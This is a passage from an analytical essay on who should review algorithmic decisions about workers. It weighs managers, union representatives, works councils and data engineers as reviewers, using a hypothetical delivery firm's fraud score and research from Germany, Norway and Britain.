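*Algorithmic management in a work context* (Jarrahi, Newlands and colleagues, 2021) draws on earlier research to describe the "algorithmic competencies" that managers and workers need in such a workplace, meaning skills that help people work productively with algorithms. These include data analysis and also critical thinking, because people must know how to challenge an output rather than assume it is right. Jarrahi and colleagues stress that the understanding has to be organisational as well as technical.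 At the delivery firm, the technical part would be recognising that the 74 depends heavily on the position data, and the organisational part would be knowing who chose the threshold, who can obtain the raw data and who can get an error corrected.

They also give reasons why managers may fail to acquire these skills or lose the ones they had. A firm may train a small group to use the new system and leave everyone else to carry out decisions they used to shape. People also learn judgement by making decisions and seeing how they turn out, and they get less of this practice once software makes the first assessment. A manager who has always started from a score may be worse at recognising an innocent explanation than one who has investigated 50 complaints from scratch. When an outside vendor supplies the software as a cloud service, managers often cannot adjust it or find out how it works.

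Jarrahi and colleagues argue that algorithmic management can strengthen management as a whole while weakening individual managers, which undermines the claim that managers already hold the power to decide. The delivery firm's directors gain closer control over 1,000 couriers, but a district manager who once decided whom to suspend now receives a list. The manager's job title stays the same, so a firm could cite it as evidence of human review long after the manager has lost that discretion.

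Jarrahi and colleagues describe two attitudes that get in the way of good judgement. One is algorithm aversion, in which people stop trusting an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it is more accurate than they are. The label "AI" may make this worse. *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?* (McKinley, Brau and colleagues, 2026) reports that managers react more strongly to errors in AI forecasts than to errors in traditional models that perform equally well. A district manager with this attitude might clear every flagged courier after one embarrassing false flag, including the 80 in 100 who did cheat.

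Jarrahi and colleagues also describe cognitive complacency, where people don't ask what lies behind an algorithm's output. It is close to automation bias, and experiments have tested how far recruiters defer to algorithms in hiring. Jarrahi and colleagues cite research suggesting that heavy workloads and time pressure increase complacency. They also suspect that it is often a kind of helplessness, because people stop questioning a system they have no power to change. If so, a training course would do little for an overworked HR officer whose overrides have no effect. Real authority may help more, at least against algorithm aversion, since other studies they cite found that people reject algorithms less when they can modify the results.

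### Loyalty to the employer

HR officers and line managers depend for their pay and promotion on the employer whose software they would be checking. An episode at Amazon shows how the employer's needs can influence individual cases. A source quoted in Fortune (2022) said that when the company was short of workers, managers joked that it didn't matter what they wrote people up for, because HR would exempt them. "It was almost impossible to get fired as a worker," the source said.

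This is one person's recollection, and the workers it describes benefited. But nothing in it suggests that HR had decided the write-ups were unfair. HR exempted people because Amazon needed to keep them, and it might well be strict again once applicants are plentiful. At the delivery firm, the courier with a 74 could keep the account in December and lose it with the same 74 in February.

HR staff can answer that being loyal to the employer doesn't require them to defend the software's decisions. Wrongful dismissals and recruiting replacements cost money, so an HR officer who stops a bad suspension is also serving the firm. This financial incentive helps protect workers who are valuable or likely to sue, but it gives much less protection to a new courier who is easy to replace and cannot afford a lawyer.

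### What happens when managers override software

Research in retail shows that managers often overrule software, which they must be willing to do if they are to be of much use as reviewers. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment*, a study of five supermarkets, found that managers consistently changed the automated advice on what to order. It suggests that they may have thought the system was flawed, or that their incentives may have differed from its goal of minimising costs.

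Work schedules are closer to decisions about workers. Kwon, Raman and Tamayo analysed five years of records from a grocery chain that used an AI tool to forecast demand and schedule staff. The records covered more than 500 stores, according to Harvard Business School. Kwon (2024), in *Essays on Labor Productivity in Retail Stores*, presents the managers' overrides as a way to increase labour productivity.

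Other research suggests that the benefit depends on the circumstances. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a summary of research at a large retailer, reports that managers improved forecasts by selectively overriding the model where past data were limited or conditions uncertain, but made results worse when they were under pressure from others or had the wrong incentives. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance* describes a study of stocking decisions in which overrides did the most good for parts with volatile demand, because managers were better than the model at anticipating changes in sales. But managers were barely more likely to override the model for those parts, with odds only 5.71% higher. If they rejected 20% of recommendations for parts with steady demand, they would reject about 21% for parts with volatile demand.

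Limiting managers' discretion can also benefit both workers and the business. In an experiment at Gap clothing stores, described by the University of North Carolina's Kenan-Flagler Business School, researchers gave staff more stable and predictable schedules, which limited managers' freedom to change shifts. Median sales rose by 7% compared with other stores, and labour productivity by 5%. Some of the stores also received extra staff, so restricting managers can't explain all of the gains. The results are still a reason not to assume that a manager's freedom to intervene is good for workers or for business.

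These studies support the view that managers have useful knowledge that software lacks, but they offer less evidence about discipline. A store manager who schedules too few people sees the queues by Saturday afternoon and can adjust the next week's schedule. A manager who wrongly suspends a courier gets no such feedback, because the courier has left and complaints may stop whether or not the courier was at fault. The personal risk also differs. People will probably forget an extra cashier on a quiet Tuesday, but a manager who clears a courier is on record as responsible if the courier steals again.

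### Pressure to agree

Amazon has been testing software that moves warehouse workers between areas as parcel volumes change. Shopifreaks' *Amazon warehouse managers don’t like an algorithm dictating their jobs* (2026) summarises a Business Insider report based on internal documents and messages. The software rechecks staffing every few minutes, and the documents projected savings of nearly 7 million labour hours and $193 million a year. Many managers ignored its recommendations or found ways around them. They complained that the software overreacted to brief slowdowns and took people away from urgent work. According to BGR's *Amazon's AI Warehouses Are Struggling With A Real Human Problem*, one manager objected that it didn't account for workers' individual strengths and weaknesses.

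One of the leaked messages shows the risk of relying on that kind of knowledge. In it, a manager asked whether the software understood that Henry, a tall, heavy man, was much better at a certain task than Henrietta, a small woman of 67. The manager may have watched both of them do the job. But a prejudiced manager would also go by sex, age and size, and a reviewer who overrides software for such reasons could introduce discrimination that the software had avoided. Briône warns of the reverse, that managers who intend to discriminate may hide behind an algorithm.

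Not all the overrides served the warehouse as a whole, either. According to IT之家's *亚马逊仓库自动化遇阻* (2026), a Chinese account of the same report, Amazon acknowledged in its documents that some sites had overstaffed areas and edited time records to conceal hours. Some managers wanted to keep more people in their own area to protect its output. The delivery firm's district managers would face the same conflict of interest.

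Amazon responded by tracking overrides more closely and planning stricter controls. "Hard enforcement is the end goal for 2026," according to one planning document. A spokesperson called the story's premise wrong and said that the company is piloting the tools at a small number of US sites, managers still make the final staffing decisions, and the quotations came from an early planning document. Amazon also had a reasonable argument for enforcement, which was that it could not measure the software's accuracy if managers kept changing the results.

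A company may be entitled to make that choice about staffing. If the delivery firm did the same with suspensions, its managers would still review every flag, but each courier they cleared would add to a count their superiors wanted to reduce. Some would carry on anyway, as the warehouse managers did, but outside platform work the Platform Work Directive would not protect them from reprisal.

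## The case for trade union representatives and works councils

Amazon's warehouse managers could override the staffing software, but the company counted their overrides and also decided their pay and promotion. Although union representatives are often company employees too, their colleagues elect them and can vote them out, and many countries make them harder to dismiss. In Germany, an employer can generally dismiss a works council member only for serious cause, and first needs the consent of the council or a court. A representative who objects to ten suspensions in a row therefore risks less than a district manager who does the same.

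Many representatives also know the work because they still do it. *Algorithmic Governance and Co-determination in Norway* (2024), a study for FEPS, a think tank close to Europe's social democratic parties, gives an example from Foodora's bicycle couriers in Oslo. According to an interviewee, the algorithm may keep sending a courier between the same pick-up point and customers up an extremely steep hill, so that the courier never recovers between climbs. A reviewer who saw only the delivery times would see that the courier was slowing down, but not why.

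Workers may also tell a representative things they would hide from the employer. Suppose the delivery firm's rules require couriers to hand food to the customer in person. The courier with the score of 74, who left three bags with a porter, can then disprove the accusation of theft only by admitting to breaking that rule. A representative can hear the whole story first and advise the courier how to tell it. The European Trade Union Confederation's reply to the Commission on the Quality Jobs Act (ETUC, 2026) cites an EU survey in which 77% wanted workers' representatives involved in the design and use of workplace technology. This is some evidence that workers trust representatives, although the figure concerns technology in general, not who should review a dismissal.

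Representatives may also notice patterns. Suppose 30% of the delivery firm's couriers belong to a union. About six of the 20 innocent couriers flagged each month would be members, and if half of them complain, the representative would hear about three cases a month. A district manager gets only about one. The HR officer gets all 20, but hears the couriers' explanations only if the officer asks for them.

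Couriers who cheated also complain. About 24 of the 80 cheaters would be members, and if a quarter of them claim to be innocent, the representative hears six false complaints along with the three true ones. A representative who believed every member would be wrong two times out of three. Members expect their representative to take their side, which helps when the representative is arguing their case but is a problem when the representative has to decide it.

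### Deciding, accompanying, auditing and bargaining

How much this partiality matters depends on the representative's role, and people who call for union involvement in human review may have any of four roles in mind.

A representative who decides the case votes on whether the courier gets the account back. This is the only role that makes the representative a reviewer with the power to override the original decision.

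A representative who accompanies the worker helps prepare the case and speaks at the hearing, but does not make the decision. British law gives workers the right to bring a union official or a colleague to a disciplinary hearing, even if the employer does not recognise a union. The companion may present and sum up the worker's case, but may not answer questions on the worker's behalf.

Auditing is a form of system oversight. The representative might check what share of flags in each district turned out to be false, without ruling on any of them. The union bargains over the rules earlier, or when the firm changes the software. It could ask the firm to raise the threshold from 70 to 80, or to count three location mismatches at the same address as one.

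These jobs can conflict. A representative who negotiated the threshold may be slow to admit that it is wrong, and one who voted for a suspension cannot credibly help the courier appeal. A large union branch can give the jobs to different people, but a lone shop steward has to do them all.

German law gives representatives a strong role in individual cases but leaves the decision to the employer. Before every dismissal, the employer must give the works council its reasons and hear the council's view, and a dismissal without this hearing is void. If the council objects to an ordinary dismissal within a week, on grounds listed in the statute, and the worker sues, the worker can generally insist on staying employed until the case ends. These rules make a bad dismissal slower and more expensive.

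### What unions ask for

Unions' own guides mostly leave decisions to management. ETUC's *Blueprint to deliver quality jobs* demands that workers have "the right to challenge and overturn AI decisions". This makes more sense as a right to take the decision to someone with the power to reverse it, because a literal right to overturn decisions would let a courier who stole meals cancel their own suspension. The blueprint doesn't specify who would have that power. In its reply to the Commission, ETUC also calls for companies to set up a governing structure in which workers and management discuss how to introduce and use AI. That would help with bargaining and perhaps auditing.

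UNI Global Union, an international federation of service workers' unions, published *Algorithmic Management*, a negotiating guide by Patrick Briône, who made the case for managers in his Acas paper. The guide lists ten demands, including a right to appeal to "a human authorised to override the algorithm". Briône again expects a manager to decide these appeals. Unions would have more say in auditing, because they and employers would jointly choose independent auditors to check the software for bias, and union representatives could see the results.

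The TUC, the confederation of British unions, takes a similar view in its 2022 guide for negotiators, *People-Powered Technology*. The guide advises representatives to seek a right to human review that goes beyond data protection law and applies to all workers. It holds employers fully responsible for the technology's decisions and says managers should keep practising their judgement. It also suggests asking what percentage of false positives and false negatives the developer expects. At the delivery firm, asking this might have revealed the 20 false flags in every 100 before anyone lost an account, provided the vendor knew the figure and would share it.

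Unions have a tactical reason to leave the decision to managers. They can more easily hold management responsible for a dismissal if a manager has signed it and no union official has. The right to request reviews in the leaked drafts of the Quality Jobs Act fits this division of labour because it concerns flawed systems.

### Norway's data shop stewards

Norwegian unions had specialist representatives for computer systems half a century ago. In 1970 the congress of the Iron and Metal Workers' Union resolved to oppose systems that treated people as programmable parts of production. Kristen Nygaard, a computer scientist who had helped design the programming language Simula, had been lecturing at the trade unions' school since 1967. At his suggestion, the union applied for public research money to build knowledge at least equal to the employers'.

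Nygaard and Bergo (1975), in *The Trade Unions*, identify Norway's first major research project conducted by a union without employers taking part. Elgsaas and Hegna (2009), in *The Development of Computer Policies in Government, Political Parties, and Trade Unions*, recount that an employers' organisation tried to move the project to an institute it felt more comfortable with, but the union refused.

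Work began in January 1971 with studies of planning and control systems, but Nygaard soon worried that the reports would sit unread on shop stewards' shelves. That autumn, the steering committee decided that only actions by the union, centrally or locally, would count as results. The researchers wrote a textbook on planning, control and data processing for union members. From the summer of 1972, union branches at four firms investigated questions at their own workplaces, with help from outside experts and the firms' own staff. The branch at Kongsberg, for example, evaluated a new control system. By the time the project ended in 1973, about 120 people had helped produce its reports.

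The first agreement on data systems followed at Viking-Askim, a car tyre manufacturer. Elgsaas and Hegna date it to 1974, while Bjerknes and Bratteteig (1995), in *User Participation and Democracy*, give 1973. In 1975 the main union confederation, LO, and the main employers' confederation, N.A.F., agreed on a national framework. The Working Environment Act of 1977 then required all Norwegian firms to inform workers and their representatives about planning and control systems, train them to understand these systems and let them take part in the design.

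Under LO and N.A.F.'s *Basic Agreement of 1978*, workers could elect shop stewards for data systems in addition to the ordinary number of stewards. All stewards were to have the time they needed for their duties, and the firm made up their lost earnings. The version from LO and N.A.F. (1982) sets out the data steward's rights in more detail:

- access to all documents about the equipment and programs that the agreement covered
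- the training needed for the role, such as courses in systems work and project administration, to a level that allowed active participation in design
- reasonable use of the firm's own specialists by the shop stewards
- outside experts at the firm's expense, if management consented and the stewards went through their confederation

The firm also had to explain its systems in language that non-specialists could understand. It had to define the purpose of each computer system and discuss any other use with the stewards beforehand.

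With these rights, a data steward at the delivery firm could have found out how much each location mismatch adds to a courier's score, but could not have reopened the account, because the agreement gave data stewards no veto over systems and no vote on individual cases.

Another part of the 1982 agreement comes closer to a review. Norwegian firms timed jobs to set piece rates, and workers elected work-study stewards as their own experts on the method. The firm trained these stewards, who were supposed to be impartial and not also serve as ordinary negotiators. If workers disputed a rate, the steward and the firm's specialist checked the measurements together and could take new ones. The confederations recommended that the firm's rate apply in the meantime and that the final rate be backdated.

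The delivery firm could copy this fairly easily. A technician chosen by the couriers and one chosen by the firm would recalculate the score of 74 without the position data, and the courier would receive back pay if the flag was false. The two sides might still disagree about whether to suspend the courier, but they would be working from the same numbers.

Norwegian workers can still elect a data steward. In training slides on the current agreement, Fellesforbundet, the union the metalworkers later merged into, describes the role and the right to outside experts at the firm's expense. Teaching slides from the University of Oslo (2022) trace a section of today's Working Environment Act to Nygaard's work with the unions. However, *Bargaining and Participation in Norway* argues that the purpose of the laws and institutions from the 1970s has shifted from democracy for its own sake towards productivity.

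The FEPS study suggests that many representatives also no longer see the subject as urgent. The researchers held 15 interviews and two focus groups with employee representatives in finance and journalism in 2023 and 2024. Digital systems were not a priority for most of them. Some saw the subject as a "luxury" for when they had time left after dealing with pay, working hours and members' problems. In a large Norwegian survey that FEPS cites, only a few representatives said they had discussed digitalisation with their employer.

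People have long disagreed about how much the projects of the 1970s achieved. Elgsaas and Hegna attribute much of the largely peaceful introduction of computers in Norway to union involvement, but Elgsaas sat on the project's steering committee. Bjerknes and Bratteteig report that the critics Philip Kraft and Jørgen Bansler claimed in 1992 that the Scandinavian research had little or no effect on society. The project did lead to rights that have lasted for decades. It is harder to know whether firms with active data stewards treated workers better than similar firms without them.

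### Experts paid for by the employer

German works councils have similar rights with more legal force behind them. Since 1972, an employer has needed the council's agreement to introduce technology that can monitor workers' behaviour or performance, and a conciliation committee decides if the two sides can't agree. Under the Works Council Modernisation Act of 2021, a council that has to assess AI no longer needs to prove that an expert is necessary, and the employer pays for the expert. The council and employer can also agree on a permanent expert. The TUC guide mistakenly attributes the 1972 co-determination right to the 2021 act as well.

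The German right has limits. The council and the employer must still agree on the expert and what the work will cost, so a reluctant employer can delay. The easier route also applies only to AI, so an employer whose software follows fixed rules can still ask the council to show why it needs an expert.

The Platform Work Directive has a comparable rule. When a platform consults workers' representatives about its automated systems, the representatives may choose an expert to help them examine the matter and form an opinion. A platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay for the expert, provided the costs are proportionate, though governments may limit how often representatives can request one. The delivery firm, with 1,000 couriers, would have to pay if the couriers are its workers rather than self-employed.

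An expert who can read raw position data and a representative who knows about the locked lobby could together answer most of the questions in the courier's case. But the directive provides the expert for consultation about systems, so a courier who needs an account back within days would have to hope that the union or a sympathetic expert would also look at an individual appeal.

### Seats in reviews and panels of fellow drivers

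Some unions have negotiated closer contact with the people who run the software. In December 2021, the Spanish unions CCOO and UGT agreed with the delivery company Just Eat to set up a joint algorithm commission. The company must tell the commission about substantial changes, and the commission can ask the person who supervises the algorithm to appear before it. In Britain, the Communication Workers Union agreed with Parcelforce that local representatives would be trained on software that tracks driving, to give them the same overview of the system as depot managers. The TUC reprints both provisions. They would make a representative much better prepared to accompany a driver, but they do not give the representative a vote on the driver's case.

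*Building Worker Voice and Power in AI Decisions* (2026) compares works councils' efforts to influence how three German technology companies adopt and use AI tools.

Uber drivers in New York gained some say in individual deactivation cases through the Independent Drivers Guild, which Uber and the Machinists' union created in 2016. The agreement allowed the guild to represent drivers who appealed against deactivation, and fellow drivers to sit on an appeals panel. The guild can't bargain over a contract as a recognised union would, and critics have questioned its independence because Uber has helped to fund it.

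A peer panel at the delivery firm would know about tower blocks and bad reception. It might be lenient, because couriers can imagine being flagged themselves. But couriers also compete for orders, so each suspension leaves slightly more work for the others. Honest couriers may also resent colleagues who make customers suspicious of everyone. The share of accounts a panel restores would not show which motive had more influence. The firm would learn more by following the reinstated couriers for six months and comparing complaints about them with complaints about unflagged couriers.

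### Authority and blame

By default, a representative has no authority to override an algorithmic decision, and this is likely to be an employer's first objection. The employer can grant that authority in an agreement, as it does when it appoints an HR officer, but whether it should is a harder question.

Suppose a manager at the delivery firm reviews the month's 100 flags and clears five of the 20 innocent couriers and four of the 80 guilty ones. The firm then lets the representative veto the remaining suspensions. The representative is good at spotting innocent couriers but tends to believe members, and vetoes the suspensions of 12 of the 15 remaining innocent couriers and 19 of the 76 remaining guilty ones. With the veto, three innocent couriers lose their accounts instead of 15, but 23 who cheated go back to work instead of four.

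Few employers would accept a veto on those terms. They might accept a weaker version, in which a suspension takes effect if the manager and the representative agree, and an outsider decides the remaining cases. The manager and the representative would settle 69 cases a month, and the outsider would hear the other 31.

Unions have their own reason to be wary of reviewing decisions. If a representative approves a courier's suspension and the courier turns out to be innocent, the union has helped to punish its own member, and the employer can cite the approval at a tribunal. The representative could reduce this risk by insisting on a record of any disagreement and missing evidence. If the representative only accompanies the worker, the union avoids the risk, but somebody who depends on the employer still makes the decision.

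### Divided loyalties and confidential data

Members' interests can also conflict. A courier may blame a missing meal on a colleague in the same union, or a change that helps cyclists may reduce scooter riders' orders. In the early 1980s, the Scandinavian project UTOPIA designed newspaper software with a union of graphical workers. Bjerknes and Bratteteig argue that the project supported these workers' control of their craft at the expense of others, including the women who typed journalists' text into the system. Bjerknes and Bratteteig belonged to a rival branch of the same research tradition, but the risk they describe exists in any union that represents one occupation.

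A union can give each side a different representative, perhaps from another branch. Representing workers outside the union is a bigger problem, since 70% of the couriers in the example are not members. German works councils have an advantage here because they represent all employees in a workplace, including non-members.

Employers also worry about confidentiality. A reviewer may see customers' complaints and other couriers' records, and a courier who learned that the software ignores distances under 100 metres could cheat from 90 metres away. But representatives have long handled confidential information. German law forbids works council members to disclose business secrets, and the Norwegian agreements required works councils to keep sensitive business information "absolutely secret" if management asked. Secrecy does make the review harder, because a representative who may not tell couriers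 how the score works can't easily ask them where it goes wrong.

### Time, skill and workplaces without a union

The representative in the earlier example hears nine complaints a month, which at an hour each would take little more than a working day. Reviewing all 100 flags would take 100 hours. The Norwegian agreements gave representatives paid time off for this work. The TUC guide quotes a model agreement from the union Unite that does the same for "new technology representatives", and under which the employer also sets up a fund to pay for their work.

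It is harder to ensure that union representatives have the necessary skill. *Trade unions and Digitalisation in Norway and the UK* (2022) cites research on the technology agreements that British unions negotiated in the 1970s and 1980s, which found that unions often became involved too late and lacked the knowledge to influence complex computer systems. Unions in Germany and the Nordic countries did better but did not always take part in high-level planning. Collins and Atkinson (2023), in *Worker voice and algorithmic management in post-Brexit Britain*, point out that ready-made software adds a difficulty because unions have no relationship with the vendor, which may treat the workings of its product as confidential.

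Some representatives may underestimate what they can do. Many of those FEPS interviewed were discouraged from joining discussions about software because they assumed they would need detailed technical knowledge. FEPS argues that the right questions about technology are not necessarily technical. Like HR managers, though, representatives still need to read the raw position data, however good their questions are. Representatives can become more involved, as they have in Norway's finance union, where they negotiate company agreements on performance measures and on how employers use data to control staff. FEPS finds this unsurprising because the finance industry adopted such technology early.

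Training representatives does not help workers who have none. Collins and Atkinson explain that even a British union that wins recognition through the statutory procedure can compel the employer to bargain over only pay, hours and holidays. The employer can refuse to discuss algorithmic discipline, evaluation and work allocation. Self-employed couriers can't elect a German works council. In Norway, where unions are much stronger than in most countries, Fafo (2026) found a "representation and participation gap" in its survey sample. Fewer workplaces in the sample had safety representatives in 2023 than in 2015, although official statistics do not show the same decline.

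In some workplaces that have no representative, a full-time union official from outside the firm could accompany workers. But a law that let only representatives review algorithmic decisions would leave workers who have no representative without a reviewer, and they may be the easiest to dismiss.

### Whether consultation improves the software

The best direct evidence on consultation comes from an OECD working paper by Anna Milanez, *Exploring win‑win outcomes of algorithmic management*. She ran a laboratory experiment with workers at three German manufacturing firms, using a simulated algorithmic management system whose design affected both productivity and job quality. Workers, managers and works council representatives consulted one another and agreed on a design that they thought would improve jobs while preserving the productivity gains.

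This result is encouraging, but it depends partly on the participants' own judgement of the design, and nobody's job was at risk in the simulation. The firms also already had works councils, so the participants were probably used to negotiating with one another. Milanez calls for studies with more participants, in other sectors and countries.

The firms in the OECD's survey that consulted workers mainly consulted managers, according to *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections*, a response from TUAC, the unions' advisory committee to the OECD. TUAC also cites Nordic evidence that algorithmic management does less harm to job satisfaction, stress and trust where workers have substantial influence over company decisions. Firms that give workers such influence may be better employers in other ways, which could explain part of the difference.

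All of this evidence concerns bargaining over systems, not whether representatives can tell an innocent courier from a guilty one. Bargaining might still help the couriers at the tower block more than a review would. If the firm agreed to count repeated mismatches at one address only once, some couriers might never reach a score of 70, whether or not they belonged to the union. Before agreeing, both sides would want to know how many thefts the new rule would miss. Finding out would mean recalculating a year of scores, which neither the representative nor the district managers could do without technical help.

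## The case for data engineers and data scientists

The district manager, the HR officer and the union representative would all need someone else to read the courier's raw position data. At the delivery firm, that person could be a data engineer, who builds and maintains the systems that collect and store data, or a data scientist, who uses the data to build and test models. The argument for making them reviewers is that some faults are visible only in logs, input data, thresholds and error rates, so even a fair and diligent reviewer will miss them if they see only a score.

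### Four faults behind a wrong flag

The courier with the score of 74 may have received it because of a gap in the GPS data. Phones usually attach a margin of error to each position. If the phone reported a spot 150 metres from the customer's door with a margin of 200 metres, the courier may have been at the door. But if the software discards the margin before it calculates the distance, it treats imprecise and precise readings alike, and the reviewer sees only "location mismatch: 3". When the signal disappears, some software repeats the last known position. The phone then seems to stay perfectly still for ten minutes, as it might if the courier were faking the position. An engineer can check whether the phone sent those readings or the software added them.

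Platforms take such signs seriously. In a notice to drivers at Seattle's main airport, Uber lists "disabling your location" as possible fraud, and Deliveroo may put an account on hold over signs of manipulated location data. Glovo, another delivery company, describes waiting near a highway as a trick that can make a courier's journey look much longer than it is, but an honest courier who happened to wait there would leave the same record.

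The evidence against a courier can also be thin. *Fired by AI?* (Stewart, 2023) reports on eleven British couriers who asked Just Eat for the data behind their removal from its app. According to the campaign group Worker Info Exchange, the company pointed to two or three orders in each case, and some of the alleged overpayments were as small as £1.35. A single bad GPS reading could therefore account for a third or half of the evidence.

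A different courier might get a high score because the account seems to belong to someone the firm has already banned. Incognia's *Account creation fraud* says that tools for finding duplicate accounts often compare device identifiers and locations, and that imprecise GPS can produce false matches. Incognia sells a rival method, so it has a reason to stress the problem, but innocent matches are plausible. Two couriers who share a flat are in the same place every night, and someone who buys a former courier's phone may have the same device identifier. The reviewer would see "linked account: yes" in both cases. An engineer could find out which detail matched and how many other couriers would match on it.

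A threshold that is too low is even harder to spot from one case. Suppose an engineer sorts the month's 100 flags by score. Thirty scored between 70 and 79, and 15 of those were false. The other 70 scored 80 or above, and five of those were false. A courier who scored 74 then has an even chance of being innocent, compared with one in five for all flagged couriers. Raising the threshold to 80 would spare 15 innocent couriers a month but let 15 who cheated keep working.

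The engineer can only do this calculation if somebody has investigated the flags properly. If the firm's reviewers approved all 100, its records would show no false flags. The errors could then pass into later models, because firms often retrain their models on newer data. Hondrich and Mollen (2024), in *Implementing employee interest along the Machine Learning Pipeline*, warn that retraining a model on data shaped by its own decisions can produce self-fulfilling prophecies. After a year of automatic approval, the delivery firm would have 1,200 examples of "fraud" to train on, and 240 of them would involve honest couriers.

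The last fault comes from using a model in a new city. Suppose the vendor trained it where most customers live in houses, and the firm then expands to a city full of tower blocks. The new city has 200 of the 1,000 couriers but produces 40 of the 100 flags and 14 of the 20 false ones. A flag there is wrong 35% of the time, compared with 10% elsewhere. Hondrich and Mollen note that models typically perform worse on real-world data than they did in training. Nowik (2023), in *Algorithmic Management in the work environment*, recommends a new impact assessment each time an employer uses an algorithm in a different place. An HR officer with a spreadsheet could count the flags in each city, but would struggle to show that the distance calculation caused the false ones.

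A reviewer may not know that a score exists. AlgorithmWatch's *Food delivery service Glovo* reports that researchers found a second, hidden score that rated a courier's performance. Glovo declined to comment on it.

### Whether technical people notice

An engineer with access to the data may still miss these faults. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested this with data scientists and two popular tools for explaining models. One tool, SHAP, estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction. At the delivery firm, it might show that much of the 74 came from the position data. The other tool builds a simpler model whose parts people can inspect one by one.

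Kaur and colleagues first interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work. They then gave 11 others at a large technology company a dataset, a model that predicted who had a high income, one of the tools and a tutorial. They had planted several problems in the data and asked questions designed to bring them out. Participants got credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion, but on average they noticed only 2.5 of the six problems.

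Some of the problems resemble the courier's. The researchers had replaced the ages of some high earners with 38, the average age, as software might do to fill a gap. Four of the 11 participants noticed. One who did not said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Only one noticed that the data listed the same type of employer under three different names. They did much better when asked whether a model trained on data from 1994 would still work, and ten doubted it would. Perhaps engineers would be equally suspicious of a model used in a new city, though the question these participants were asked was itself a strong hint.

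In a follow-up survey of 197 people with machine-learning experience, some saw charts that researchers had altered to make the least important inputs look like the most important. They had less confidence in the model than people who saw the real charts, but were about as willing to put it into use. Across all groups, roughly two-thirds thought the model was ready. More experienced participants read the charts more accurately and were more cautious about using the model, which supports choosing senior engineers as reviewers. The simpler model was easier to read than SHAP's output, so the choice of software affects how well anyone can review a model.

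Kaur and colleagues had no comparison group without technical training. *The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) compared 96 American students on an AI course with 83 people who knew nothing about programming or AI ("XAI" stands for explainable AI). Everyone watched videos of three robots fetching supplies across a field of boulders and lava. The robots behaved identically, but one gave reasons for its moves, one only announced them, and one displayed unlabelled numbers. These were the software's estimates of how good each possible move was, with no explanation of why one move was better than another.

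Both groups trusted the numbers too much, the AI students more so. Their odds of giving the numerical robot a higher rank were 2.15 times those of the other group. They found it harder to understand than the robot that announced its moves, but considered it more intelligent. Many thought they could use the numbers to find faults later, even though they didn't know what the numbers meant. People without AI training tended to make a similar mistake for the opposite reason, and some thought the robot must be intelligent because they could not understand it.

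The AI group were students, not working engineers. Both groups judged robots in a game, and Ehsan and colleagues measured opinions rather than whether people caught errors. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that technical training keeps a reviewer from trusting a number too much. An engineer may be quicker than an HR officer to assume that a 74 came from a sound calculation.

Engineers can test an explanation, which most other reviewers can't do. They can remove the position data and recalculate the score, or look for other couriers flagged at the same address. But they have to know what to test. One of Kaur and colleagues' participants remarked that it was hard to evaluate the tool's output without a hypothesis, and at the delivery firm the best hypothesis would come from the courier, who knows about the locked lobby. AI assistants can now write much of the code for such a check,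 so an HR officer may need an engineer less often than when these studies took place, but someone still has to ask the courier what happened.

### Explaining a poor measure

Even a correct explanation may not help much if the software measures the wrong thing, as Sandy Gould argues in a chapter of Ponce Del Castillo's collection *Artificial intelligence, labour and society* (2024). The chapter centres on construct validity, which is how closely a measure captures what someone wants to know. Productivity is hard to measure in many jobs, so employers buy monitoring software that records what computers can easily count, such as emails sent or time spent in a program. They may also rely on the vendor to interpret the results. Gould doubts that an employer could defend this convincingly to an employment tribunal.

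Explainable AI doesn't solve the problem, because its explanations are limited to the data and settings people have given it. At the delivery firm, a tool might correctly attribute the 74 to three complaints and three location mismatches. But the firm wants to know whether the courier stole the food. The mismatches only measure the distance between a phone and a point on a map, so an engineer could verify every step of the calculation and still suspend an honest courier.

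Engineers can test whether mismatches indicate fraud, because someone can often eventually establish what happened. They could take 200 past mismatches that the firm investigated thoroughly and count how many involved theft. If only 30 did, the firm should give mismatches less weight. This works less well for judging whether someone is a good colleague or a productive designer, because there may be no agreed answer to compare the score with. Gould thinks AI might find useful patterns where a workplace already has good measures, but that people must still work out why those patterns exist.

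### Knowledge of the work and of the law

Engineers often lack the knowledge to interpret what they find. Hondrich and Mollen give the example of software that counts messages between colleagues. Two people who sit opposite each other may send none because they talk instead.

Ponce Del Castillo describes a case from outside employment in which technical staff built a tool without such knowledge. The French tax authority developed it with Capgemini and Google to find undeclared swimming pools and outbuildings, but did not involve its land surveyors. The service that uses the tool has since noticed a fall in quality.

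Engineers are also unlikely to know employment law. An engineer might establish that the courier left all three meals with a porter, which breaks the firm's rule about handing food over in person. But this may not justify a suspension if the firm never enforced the rule. The usual reply is that engineers can establish the technical facts and leave the decision to someone else, just as Acas separates investigation from decision in misconduct cases.

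*Between control and participation* (Krzywdzinski, Schneiß and Sperling, 2024), a German case study, gives some idea of how that division works in practice. A logistics company with more than 10,000 employees ("LogisticsCorp") used software from a vendor with about 50 employees ("AnalyticsTech") to record warehouse workers' movements through wearable and fixed sensors. The researchers conducted 16 interviews, observed one site for two days and attended two of the vendor's workshops. The company used the data to improve its processes, and its agreement with the works councils ruled out monitoring individual performance.

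| Phase | Managers | Process engineers | Data scientists | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting goals | Head office started the project and agreed its aims with site managers, the vendor and works councils | No leading role | No leading role | Attended information meetings; works councils secured anonymity and voluntary participation |
| Producing data | Site managers helped to set aims for their own site | Decided what to measure, who should wear sensors and where to install the rest | Supplied the vendor's technical knowledge | Pointed out problems; could refuse to wear sensors |
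| Analysing data | Site managers helped to identify problems and suggest improvements | Led the analysis and proposed changes | Turned raw data into charts and indicators | Took no part |

The process engineers, who design and improve how the work is done, had more influence than the data scientists, who mainly provided a service. One engineer described working through about 500 charts in a single project to find anomalies and suggest changes. The engineers warned against relying too much on the output, because there were always some incorrect measurements. They visited the site and talked to people before measuring anything, so they already had ideas about what might be wrong.

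This suggests that a dispatcher or former courier who has learned to analyse data might be a better technical reviewer for the delivery firm than the person who built the score. Krzywdzinski and colleagues expect the relationship between engineers and data scientists to be similar at other companies, but say further studies need to confirm this. LogisticsCorp's engineers also never had to decide whether a worker was guilty of anything.

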